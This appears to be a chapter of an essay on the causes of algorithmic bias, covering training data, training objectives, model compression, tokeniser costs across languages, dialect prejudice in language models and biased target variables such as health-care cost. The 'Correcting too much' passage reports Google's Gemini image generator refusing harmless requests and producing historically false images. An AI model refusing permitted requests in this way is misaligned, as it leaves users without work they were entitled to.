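Holstein and colleagues interviewed people who build products, and most said that their teams saw the training data, not the model, as the most important place to intervene. In a follow-up survey of 267 practitioners, 21% of respondents said their teams had tried to fix a fairness problem. The most common step, which 73% of those teams took, was to collect more data. Researchers, however, had mostly treated the dataset as fixed and devised ways to adjust the model. Holstein and colleagues thought that the available methods often shaped fairness tools more than practitioners' needs did, which is the same method-first development whose effects the field tries to correct.

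The survey shows what teams tried but not whether it worked. Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had received press coverage for bias, so their participants may have cared about fairness more than most. Even so, 36% of the survey's respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all.

Targeted collection works best when a team knows exactly what is missing. An engineer on an essay-marking product told Holstein and colleagues that it needed examples of African American students with high marks, which were rare in its data. Collecting more essays at random would add few of these, and finding them could mean paying people to mark everything. Customers of an image-captioning product complained that it misidentified major celebrities from some countries, but nobody on the team knew what all those celebrities looked like, so they could not easily choose the right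 pictures to add.

**Consent-based test sets** let a team measure gaps between groups without using its customers' data. The 401 volunteers in the police tests came from acting and extras agencies and from the police cadets, and they agreed to the use of their images in the tests. To test live recognition, they walked past the cameras in real crowds, wearing badges that staff scanned on each walk. Such a set takes a lot of work to build and still covers some groups poorly. The police volunteers included only 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, and the laboratory reported no separate results for them. The other 180,000 or so images in the tests were custody photographs of people who had not volunteered.

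**Disaggregated evaluation** can reveal a problem that a team then traces to its data. Using a carefully built test set, one team in Holstein and colleagues' study found that its software often labelled pictures of female doctors as nurses because of imbalances in the training data. But in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues found that 33 practitioners from ten product teams had trouble deciding which groups to compare, which measures to use and where to get test data. Business pressures also led teams to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. Small samples also make accuracy hard to measure precisely. With 100 people, the clinic can measure an accuracy of 70% only to within about nine percentage points either way. To get within three, it would need about 900.

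Documentation helps people who did not collect the data or build the model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a dataset's creators explain why they made it, whom it covers, how they collected it and what it is unsuitable for. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar short document for models, with intended uses and separate results for each group. A clinic that bought a model could learn from its card that the developer had never tested it on patients who use interpreters. But a card can only include results that somebody has measured. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of about 32,000 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face, found that developers filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation much less often than the one on training.

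**Reweighting** makes the records of a small group count for more in training, as Amsterdam tried with a welfare model. The clinic could count each minority-language record 19 times, which would give both groups equal influence. This keeps training from sacrificing accuracy on the smaller group for accuracy on the larger one, but it adds no new information. If the 500 patients happen to include unusually many ill people, reweighting increases the effect of that accident on the model. Some methods need no group labels because they give more weight to the cases a model gets wrong. Wang, Yin and colleagues warn that those cases may just be unusual, in which case the extra weight does not help disadvantaged groups.

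### The dispute over demographic data

Most of these remedies depend on knowing who belongs to which group, and organisations often lack this information. Schools in the United States typically stop companies from collecting it about individual pupils, and EU privacy law restricts the collection of data on race, religion and sexuality. Some critics think these barriers protect people and that a campaign for better data could itself do harm.

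*Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, by Andrus and Villeneuve, describes several ways this could happen. A record of someone's ethnicity or sexuality can help another organisation to discriminate against them, and governments increasingly request data that companies hold. Organisations can also reuse data for a new purpose. The US government developed a tool in 2019 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and recommend programmes for them. The next year, federal prisons began using it to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. People may respond by hiding information. Far fewer users of the dating app Grindr shared their HIV status after they learned that the company had passed it to analytics firms.

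Better data can also make surveillance more effective. If police software recognises Black women more accurately, the police will mistakenly suspect fewer of them but will also be better able to track them. Andrus and Villeneuve note that institutions have often collected data intrusively from disadvantaged communities in the name of better services. Members of those communities may therefore have good reason to refuse to provide their data, even when a team means well.

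Companies also risk misclassifying people. People can state their own group, but many will decline to. A company can instead ask workers to label people or use software to guess, but either method may put someone in a category they would reject. One hiring company in Holstein and colleagues' study built a tool to estimate sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but found it unreliable and decided against using it.

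Wrong group labels can also make a gap in accuracy look smaller than it is. Suppose a model is correct for 95% of the clinic's 9,500 majority-language patients and 70% of its 500 minority-language patients. Suppose also that a tool that guesses language from surnames correctly labels 80% of the minority-language patients but puts 5% of the majority-language patients in the same group. The group it labels as minority-language will then contain 400 people who belong there and 475 who do not. If the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the model will appear to be correct for about 84% of that group and 95% of the other, a gap of about 11 percentage points instead of the true 25.

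Defenders of collecting demographic data reply, as one practitioner told Holstein and colleagues, that "it's really hard to fix things that you can't measure." Leaving race out of a model does not solve the problem, because other features may carry much of the same information. Andrus and Villeneuve accept much of this reply. They point out that many American states and localities failed to record the race of people with COVID-19 early in the pandemic, which obscured how badly the disease was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino communities. They want any collection to have a clear and limited purpose, real consent, strong security and a say for the groups concerned.

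Much of the dispute is therefore about who holds the data and what else they can do with it. Using a separate test set of volunteers resolves many of the privacy objections, because a company can measure a gap without labelling every customer. It does not resolve the objection to surveillance, because the police can use the same results to improve a system that some communities do not want. Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, and Google recorded about 600 hours of African American English under another arrangement, in which the university kept ownership of the recordings and control over who else may use them. For groups too small for reliable statistics, Andrus and Villeneuve recommend small-scale and qualitative research, such as asking people directly how a system has treated them.

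## The case that the choice of method is also a cause

Two models trained on the same records can differ in how well they serve a small group. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, Sara Hooker (2021) criticised the belief, which she found surprisingly common among her fellow researchers, that a model adds no bias beyond what is in its data. Developers' decisions, such as what training should minimise and how far to shrink the finished model, can help or harm people who are rare in the data.

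Hooker also thinks changing the design can be less of a burden than repairing the data. Hooker points out that a team rebalancing a dataset has to know in advance which characteristics matter. It also needs labels for those characteristics and for every possible proxy for them.

### What training minimises

Models are usually trained to minimise average error. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 applicants, 900 from a majority and 100 from a minority, and the scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Majority applicants can do the job if they score 50 or more. Minority applicants can do it if they score 40 or more, because they all took the test in their second language and it understates their ability. The model has to use one cut-off for everyone.

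| Cut-off | Majority errors | Minority errors | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 of 900 (0%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1% |
| 45 | 45 of 900 (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 5% |
| 40 | 90 of 900 (10%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 9% |
| 40 for second-language applicants, 50 for others | 0 of 900 (0%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 0% |

A cut-off of 50 makes the fewest mistakes, and all ten are rejections of qualified minority applicants. Each point the cut-off drops below 50 lets in nine unqualified majority applicants for every additional qualified minority applicant, so training that minimises average error will keep it at 50.

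The records in this example are accurate, and the minority's share of them is correct. Having ten times as many applicants would not change the best cut-off. With 500 applicants from each group, each one-point move between 40 and 50 would add exactly as many errors in one group as it removed in the other, so every cut-off in that range would produce the same total number of errors. Balancing the data would therefore remove the advantage of 50 without making 45 better than the other cut-offs in the range.

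Recording the language of the test works better than either single cut-off, because it removes the errors instead of moving them from one group to another. Without that feature, some errors are unavoidable, and the training objective determines who bears them. The choice of objective therefore matters even if, as someone who blames the data could fairly argue, the missing feature was a gap in the data.

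### Training for the worst-served group

Worst-group training minimises the average error in the group where it is highest, rather than the average error across all groups combined. For a cut-off t between 40 and 50, the majority's error rate is (50 − t)% and the minority's is (t − 40)%. The larger of the two is lowest when they are equal, at t = 45.

In this example, the employer makes 40 more mistakes overall, because it accepts 45 unqualified people in order to accept five more qualified ones. An employer might well refuse to do that. A clinic choosing whom to telephone might agree to it, because 45 needless calls do little harm and missing five patients could do a lot. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an illustration on artificial data with a similar pattern. Average training is right for 97% of the majority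 and 58% of the minority, while worst-group training is right for 83% and 82%.

The downside can be much smaller on real data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained image models to tell whether a celebrity's hair was blond or dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so a model could do well by treating a man's face as a sign of dark hair.

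| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, full training | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group error, full training | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Average error, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Worst-group error, stopped early | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With full training, the new objective made no difference. A large network can fit every training photograph perfectly, which leaves the objective no error to reduce in any group. The model still fails on new photographs of the rare group. Stopping training early prevents the perfect fit, so there is still error for the objective to reduce.

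These four results are good evidence for Hooker's view, because all four used the same photographs. They also support Hooker's warning that the length of training can affect under-represented groups. When training minimised average error, stopping early cut accuracy for the worst-served group from 41% to 25% and barely changed the average. Hooker gives the same warning about differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can learn from any one person. It protects people's records, but it can hide a pattern that only a few people share.

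Worst-group training needs a group label for every training example, which is one of the burdens that Hooker hoped design changes would avoid. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, compared five methods of this general kind on image tasks with very few minority examples, too few to tune the methods reliably. Four of the methods needed group labels, which teams often cannot get. The fifth needed none and was the most consistent. It generates altered copies of the training images to teach the model which features to ignore.

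In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a large comparison on electronic health records. They concluded that teams may have to collect more data or less noisy data to do better for a group of patients than standard practice allows. So changing the objective can help a great deal when a model relies on a misleading shortcut, as the hair-colour model did, but less when the records contain too little information about the patients.

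Some fairness rules can also make matters worse. The employer could satisfy a rule that only requires equal error rates by leaving the cut-off at 50 and deliberately misjudging 90 majority applicants. Both groups would then have an error rate of 10%, and nobody would benefit. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) calls this levelling down and reports that many popular fairness methods cause it. Worst-group training does not reward this change, because the worst error rate would still be 10%. A team can detect levelling down by reporting each group's accuracy as well as the gap.

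### Shrinking the model

Developers often compress a finished model so it can run on a phone or a cheaper computer. Pruning removes many of the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, also used the task of recognising blond hair. When they pruned 95% of the model's weights, overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the model wrongly labelled people as blond rose by half for men and by 6% for women. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training photographs and blond women 14%. Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression preserves overall accuracy by giving up accuracy on rare cases.

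However, the men's rate started at only 0.9% and stayed well below the women's 4.1% even after it rose. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that compression harms groups unevenly than that it harms the group with the most errors. The amount of pruning also matters. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found a clear increase in bias between groups only when pruning removed at least 95% of the weights.

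Most work on language models concerns quantisation. The simplest version divides every weight by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. With N bits per weight, the step is the largest weight divided by 2^(N−1) − 1. If the largest weight is 0.7, four bits give a step of 0.1, and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. Three bits give a step of about 0.23, and the same weight becomes about 0.23. More advanced methods use sample text to find the rounding that changes the model's output least. Developers commonly use English samples, so the rounding is not chosen to preserve the model's output in Arabic.

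*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad comparison across languages. On automatic tests, a large quantised model lost 0.7% of its score in languages with Latin script and 1.9% in others. The tests showed a loss of 1.7% in Japanese and 0.3% in French, while human judges' ratings implied losses of about 16% in both. The judges' ratings are a reason to distrust small losses on automatic tests, but they do not show that French speakers fared better than Japanese speakers.

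Small models with heavy compression show the widest gaps. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) used English samples to reduce two models with about three billion weights each to three bits per weight. In one model, perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text, rose to 1.35 times its original level for English and 4.37 times for Arabic. The same model's score on exam questions fell from 65% to 42% in English and from 50% to 28% in Korean. The two languages lost a similar number of points, but the Korean score ended close to the 25% expected from guessing.

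Milder compression of a bigger model may do no such harm. In *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025), Borgersen and Goodwin tested a model with 70 billion weights and found that compression harmed performance in other languages no more than in English. The problem is still not trivial, because poorly served languages and a shortage of computing power often occur in the same places, as Marchisio and colleagues note. The people who most need a small model may therefore get the worst version of it.

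Some repairs take little computing time. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) found that sample text in other languages, or in several languages, can preserve quality better than English text alone. Thomas added a small correction for each language to already compressed models. Each correction took under 20 minutes to train and recovered 70–83% of the loss in perplexity for Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean on nearly every test. The corrections recovered much less of the loss on exam questions, averaging 28% in one model and 17% in the other.

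Compression can also change how a model treats people, in directions that are hard to predict. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantised versions. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even when the average bias score did not change. While the average stayed stable, bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. They found no general trend in either direction, whereas *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that most quantisation made models less fair overall. A team therefore has reason to run its disaggregated evaluation on the compressed version that people will use, because the original model's results may not apply to it.

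### Why some languages cost more

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. A program called a tokeniser splits the text. It usually learns its tokens by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in its training text until its vocabulary is full. Common English words end up as one token each, while a word in a script that rarely appeared in the training text may stay in many small pieces.

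Companies charge for their models by the token and limit how many tokens a model can process at once. If a language needs twice as many tokens for the same text, processing that text costs twice as much at the same price per token, and only half as much text fits within the limit. Petrov and colleagues drew attention to this in 2023, when they found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same text.

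*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured the gap again on about 2,000 sentences professionally translated into the languages of India. The table shows how many tokens each language needs for every English token.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Urdu | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Tamil | 7.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
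| Odia | 12.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Santali | 12.8 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 1.8 |

The tokeniser OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o cut the number of tokens for Hindi by about two-thirds but slightly raised it for Santali. A tokeniser from the Indian company Sarvam does much better on both languages. But an earlier Sarvam tokeniser needed 7.4 times as many tokens for Urdu as for English, and 11.8 times as many for Santali. A product made for Indian languages can therefore still leave out some of India's minorities.

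Arimbur and colleagues estimated what this would mean for a customer-support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month. With GPT-4o it would cost about 57,000 rupees in English, 103,000 in Marathi and 284,000 in Odia. With Sarvam-105B, the Odia version would cost about 5,000 rupees, less than a tenth of the price of the English version with GPT-4o. A company that picks a model out of habit could conclude that it cannot afford to serve Odia speakers when a different choice would make them cheap to serve. (The estimates do not cover the quality of the answers.)

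Other recent measurements show the same uneven progress. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, found that Amharic needed about 10 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokeniser and 6.8 times as many with GPT-4o's. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, tested seven tokenisers of widely used models, including Claude's, and found that even French needs 31–58% more tokens than English. On the six tokenisers that Serval could test more widely, Khmer needed between 2.4 and 14 times as many tokens as English. All these researchers work for organisations developing their own tokenisers or models, which gives them an interest in finding a problem, but anyone can repeat most of the counts with public tools.

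The design of tokenisers, as well as the dominance of English in the text they learn from, can make some languages need more tokens than others. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenisers, each on a single language, for 97 languages. Even with the same amount of text and the same vocabulary size, some languages needed many more tokens than others. Training on translations of the same material did not help much, but choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language did. Letting tokens run across the spaces between words also helped, because languages differ in how many spaces they use to express the same thing.

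The mix of data still matters when one tokeniser serves several languages. In Serval's small experiment with French and English, raising the share of French in the training text from nothing to a quarter reduced the number of tokens for French from about 1.8 times the English figure to 1.17 times. A larger share helped French little more and made the tokenisation of English worse. It is less certain that extra tokens also make a model's answers worse. Serval cites a study of 16 African languages in which accuracy was lower where words split into more pieces, but Arnett and colleagues point to careful experiments in English that found no such relationship.

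### One default model in many products

Building on a general-purpose model is probably the most common form of method-first development today, and it means one developer's design decision can affect thousands of products. Câmara argues that a company that adapts such a model with its own data mainly changes the model's style and format, and keeps its tokeniser and most of its knowledge and associations. Serval's attempt to repair the tokeniser of Qwen3, a Chinese model, supports part of this argument. Adding about 24,000 French tokens only lowered the token count for French from 1.56 to 1.43 times that for English.

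Prejudice about dialects seems to carry over into language models in the same way. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues gave models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer. The associations with African American English were more negative than any that researchers had recorded from people since the 1930s. When the text stated that a person was Black, the associations were much more favourable. Larger models were no better, and training on human feedback hid the prejudice without removing it.

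*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) extended the method to housing. The researchers took 260 tweets in African American English, each with a standard American English equivalent, from an existing collection and added versions in standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then measured how likely ten models were to apply words such as "reliable" or "risky" to the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective, they subtracted the model's score after standard American English from its score after the other variety, so any difference had to come from the dialect. All ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words. Standard Nigerian English was judged more favourably than standard American English for tenants but less favourably as the relationship became more personal, which suggests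 that the models respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to the speaker's identity.

This study measured word associations, not decisions about real tenants. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them. But all ten models, from a range of developers, showed the same pattern, so a landlord's software company could not avoid it just by changing supplier. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested decisions as well as associations, and every model was biased in both.

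Models also tend to replace dialect with standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that after the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models were more likely to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" than with "Imma stay in my room". This matters most in products that edit or complete people's writing.

Part of the cause is in the data. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major training sets, partly because developers' filters remove a disproportionate share of it. But developers choose those filters, and they also choose the reward models that score a language model's answers during later training. These reward models tend to give African American English lower scores.

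Repairs after training have had mixed results. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) found that extra training reduced the bias for some traits when a model judged one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it compared two tweets. A product that ranks people against each other could therefore show more bias than a test of single texts would suggest. Researchers had more success in the study of the dishes example, where they changed the model's internal activity while it ran. They found the direction in which that activity differed between the two dialects and shifted it towards African American English. This improved the match with the user's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative they tried.

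In a 2023 study by Gadiraju and colleagues, 56 people with disabilities questioned a conversational model about disability. They seldom found its answers openly offensive, but they recognised stereotypes from their own lives, such as the disabled person who exists to inspire others. A filter that only detects insults would miss these stereotypes. Models have changed a great deal since the study, so it is better evidence of what to test for than of how current models behave.

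### Languages nobody would have paid for

For many groups, the realistic alternative to a flawed general-purpose model is no product. Few companies would pay to build a translator for Wolof or Fon alone. In 2022, Meta released a single translation model for 200 languages. In 2024, Google used a general language model to help add 110 languages to Google Translate, including Wolof and Fon, and about a quarter of the new languages were African. A model that learns many languages together can apply what it learns from one to its relatives, so a language with little text can benefit from related languages with more.

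Some benefits are accidental. Câmara found that a tokeniser built for Portuguese needed about 24% fewer tokens for Guarani and Quechua than any global one he tested, perhaps because the two languages' spelling has Spanish and Portuguese roots. Blind people have also gained from a general-purpose model, which the app Be My Eyes has used since 2023 to describe photographs for them. This used to require an available volunteer.

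This is the best reply to the case against method-first development, and it is largely convincing on exclusion. It is weaker on prejudice, because a model can serve a new group and still be biased against its members, as the results on Nigerian Pidgin suggest. It also doesn't justify accepting whichever model comes first. For an Odia speaker, the tokenisers of two current models differ more than threefold, which a company can measure in an afternoon.

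### Correcting too much

In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini image generator for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and some showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google soon stopped it from producing pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

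The rule had a reasonable aim. A generator that draws nearly every doctor as a white man repeats a stereotype that someone asking for "a doctor" has not requested. But a request for a soldier from a particular army and year limits who can accurately be shown, and the same rule made those pictures false. The mistake resembles the single cut-off in the hiring example, since one rule covered two kinds of case and ignored the information that distinguished them.

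Developers need to take similar care with dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found the corrections hurtful, and other research in which speakers wanted to choose when a model uses their dialect. A developer that made its model answer in African American English whenever it detected the dialect would fix the first problem but deny speakers that choice.

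## The case that these systems often predict the wrong thing

The clinic could balance its records, train its model to suit the worst-served group and still call the wrong patients. Its records show who missed an appointment, but someone who keeps every appointment and misunderstands a prescription may need a call more than someone who forgot a check-up. Better data and a better method would only make the model more accurate at predicting missed appointments. Some researchers think data-first teams make their most serious mistake when they use whatever outcome they have on record as the target variable.

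A poor target harms minorities through label bias, which occurs when the records understate some groups' needs more than others'. If the records instead understated every patient's need by 30%, the patients would still be in the right order, and a clinic with time for 50 calls would call the same 50 people.

### Three forms of label bias

An accurate record can be a poor proxy if it measures something other than what the system is meant to predict. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tried to find fraudulent benefit claims by using any inaccuracy in a claim as a proxy for fraud. Fraud depends on the claimant's intent, which is hard to establish, so the records also counted honest mistakes. People who found the forms difficult would have looked more dishonest. Investigators later found that the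 algorithm's error rates differed between groups, including by age and disability, though the proxy may not be the only reason.

A proxy can also be too crude. The Scientific American opinion article *Without Small Data, AI in Health Care Contributes to Disparities* criticises a diabetes project that recorded only "yes" or "no" for whether patients followed their treatment. A patient who lived more than an hour by bus from the medical centre would get the same "no" as one who had lost interest in treatment.

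In other cases, the model is trained to predict a decision that somebody made, and it learns that person's prejudices. Coston gives the example of St George's, a medical school that withdrew an admissions algorithm because it had learned from past decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reports a similar problem with applications to a master's programme, where models trained on numerical summaries of the applicants' text could reproduce biases in earlier evaluations. One correction is to even out the model's results across groups, but this could penalise qualified applicants from some of them.

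A university could avoid copying its past selectors by predicting how well applicants would do as students, but it would have results only for the people those selectors admitted. In this remaining form of label bias, an organisation knows the outcome only for people it has checked or given a chance. The coeliac model had this problem because doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill. Arrest records have the same problem because the police can arrest people only for offences they discover.

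*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) explains how this affects predictions of reoffending. Two people may be equally likely to commit another crime, but the one who lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model can therefore make it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. The article cites research by Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel, who concluded that leaving the neighbourhood out is better in such a case. Adding a feature removed every error in the earlier hiring example because the recorded outcomes there were correct.

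Selective checking can also create a feedback loop. In a hypothetical city with two districts, North and South, people commit the same number of offences in each. The police have 100 officers, and each officer records two offences a year wherever they work. The force starts with 60 officers in North and 40 in South, so it records 120 offences in North and 80 in South. A model trained on these records predicts more crime in North, so the force moves ten officers there each year.

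| Year | Officers in North | Officers in South | Offences recorded in North | Offences recorded in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 140 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 160 | 40 |

North's share of recorded crime rises from 60% to 80% although neither district has changed, and each year's records seem to confirm the previous prediction. A more cautious force might divide its officers in proportion to recorded crime. It would then always keep 60 officers in North and 40 in South, so the original mistake would neither grow nor disappear.

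This force could discover the mistake by dividing recorded offences by the number of officers, which gives two per officer in both districts. That would not work if officers in one district also stopped people more readily or overlooked less. An organisation can get better evidence by checking some people or places at random, whatever the model predicts. The same applies to a welfare office that trains a model on its past investigations.

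### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best evidence that the target can be the main problem comes from a study of a US algorithm that selected patients with complex health needs for extra help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined how the algorithm worked at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, scores and target variable, as well as records of what later happened to the patients, access that outside researchers rarely get.

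The data covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all with health insurance. Each year, the algorithm scored every patient using the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

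Obermeyer and colleagues compared how ill Black and white patients with the same score were in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and other measurements also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

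The algorithm was trained to predict the cost of a patient's care, and it was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, the following year's care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have found little wrong. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist appointments, though more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system.

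A simple formula shows why more accurate predictions could not have solved the problem. Suppose that patients' needs range from 0 to 100 and that

recorded cost = need × access,

where access is the share of the care they need that patients actually receive. Group A has an access of 1, group B has an access of 0.7, and the hospital selects everyone whose cost is at least 56. A patient in group A qualifies with a need of 56 / 1 = 56, but a patient in group B must have a need of 56 / 0.7 = 80. The hospital will select someone in group A with a need of 60 and pass over someone in group B with a need of 75, whose recorded cost is only 52.5.

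This happens even though the model predicts every cost perfectly, so extra records from group B would not help. If needs are spread evenly in both groups, the hospital will select 44% of group A and 20% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.45. It could lower the cut-off for group B to 56 × 0.7 = 39.2, but that would work only if everyone in the group had the same access. Someone in group B with an access of 0.4 would still be selected only if their need reached 98. If the hospital measured need more directly, it would not have to guess each person's access.

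### What changing the target achieved

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, not from an algorithm with a new target. Obermeyer and colleagues compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no algorithm can know in advance.

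They tested the effect of the target by training three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. They used two-thirds of their data for training and the rest for testing. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Target variable | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the selected patients |
|---|---|---|---|
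| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected also accounted for more of the illness, though less of the cost. The increase is smaller than the simulation suggests, but it is stronger evidence of what a hospital could achieve, because the algorithm had to predict from the records available beforehand.

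Asking doctors to review the scores made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked people at random from each score band. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same data and training process but changed the prediction target from cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the study appeared, the new version was an experiment that the manufacturer hoped to build into a later release.

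A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target. It can understate the needs of people with poor access to care, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. This is unlikely to explain the main finding, since laboratory results also showed Black patients to be sicker. Using such results could improve the target, although a hospital has them only for people it has tested.

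### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is a famous example of a model learning from past hiring, but it is harder to interpret. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models recognised about 50,000 terms, and the tool gave applicants between one and five stars.

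By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool was not treating men and women alike for technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon changed the models to treat those terms neutrally, but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways.

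In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data will almost inevitably reproduce the existing workforce. The same criticism applies to using current employees as the model of a good hire, as the assessment company pymetrics did. Coston also uses Amazon as an example of how earlier hiring decisions can pass on bias when they are used as a proxy for success at work.

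Dastin does not say what outcome the models learned to predict, and the right remedy depends on that outcome. If they scored how closely a résumé resembled the ones Amazon already had, the word "women's" could have lowered a score just because it was rare, and more résumés from women might have helped. If they predicted whom recruiters had chosen, and recruiters had turned down women with the same qualifications as successful men, more résumés would have led the models to reproduce that prejudice more accurately. Predicting how well people did the job would have been better than either, but managers' ratings can also be biased, and Amazon would have had none for applicants it rejected.

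Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, with results that were almost random, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to penalise women from ordinary hiring records, though we can infer little from it about how many applicants the tool harmed.

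### How a target moves towards the available data

The health-care algorithm had a single target that outsiders could examine. Passi and Barocas watched a target change during fieldwork from June to November 2017, which produced more than 50 interviews and over 400 pages of notes. The CarCorp project moved from predicting dealers' decisions to predicting credit scores above 500 as the team made a series of choices that each seemed reasonable.

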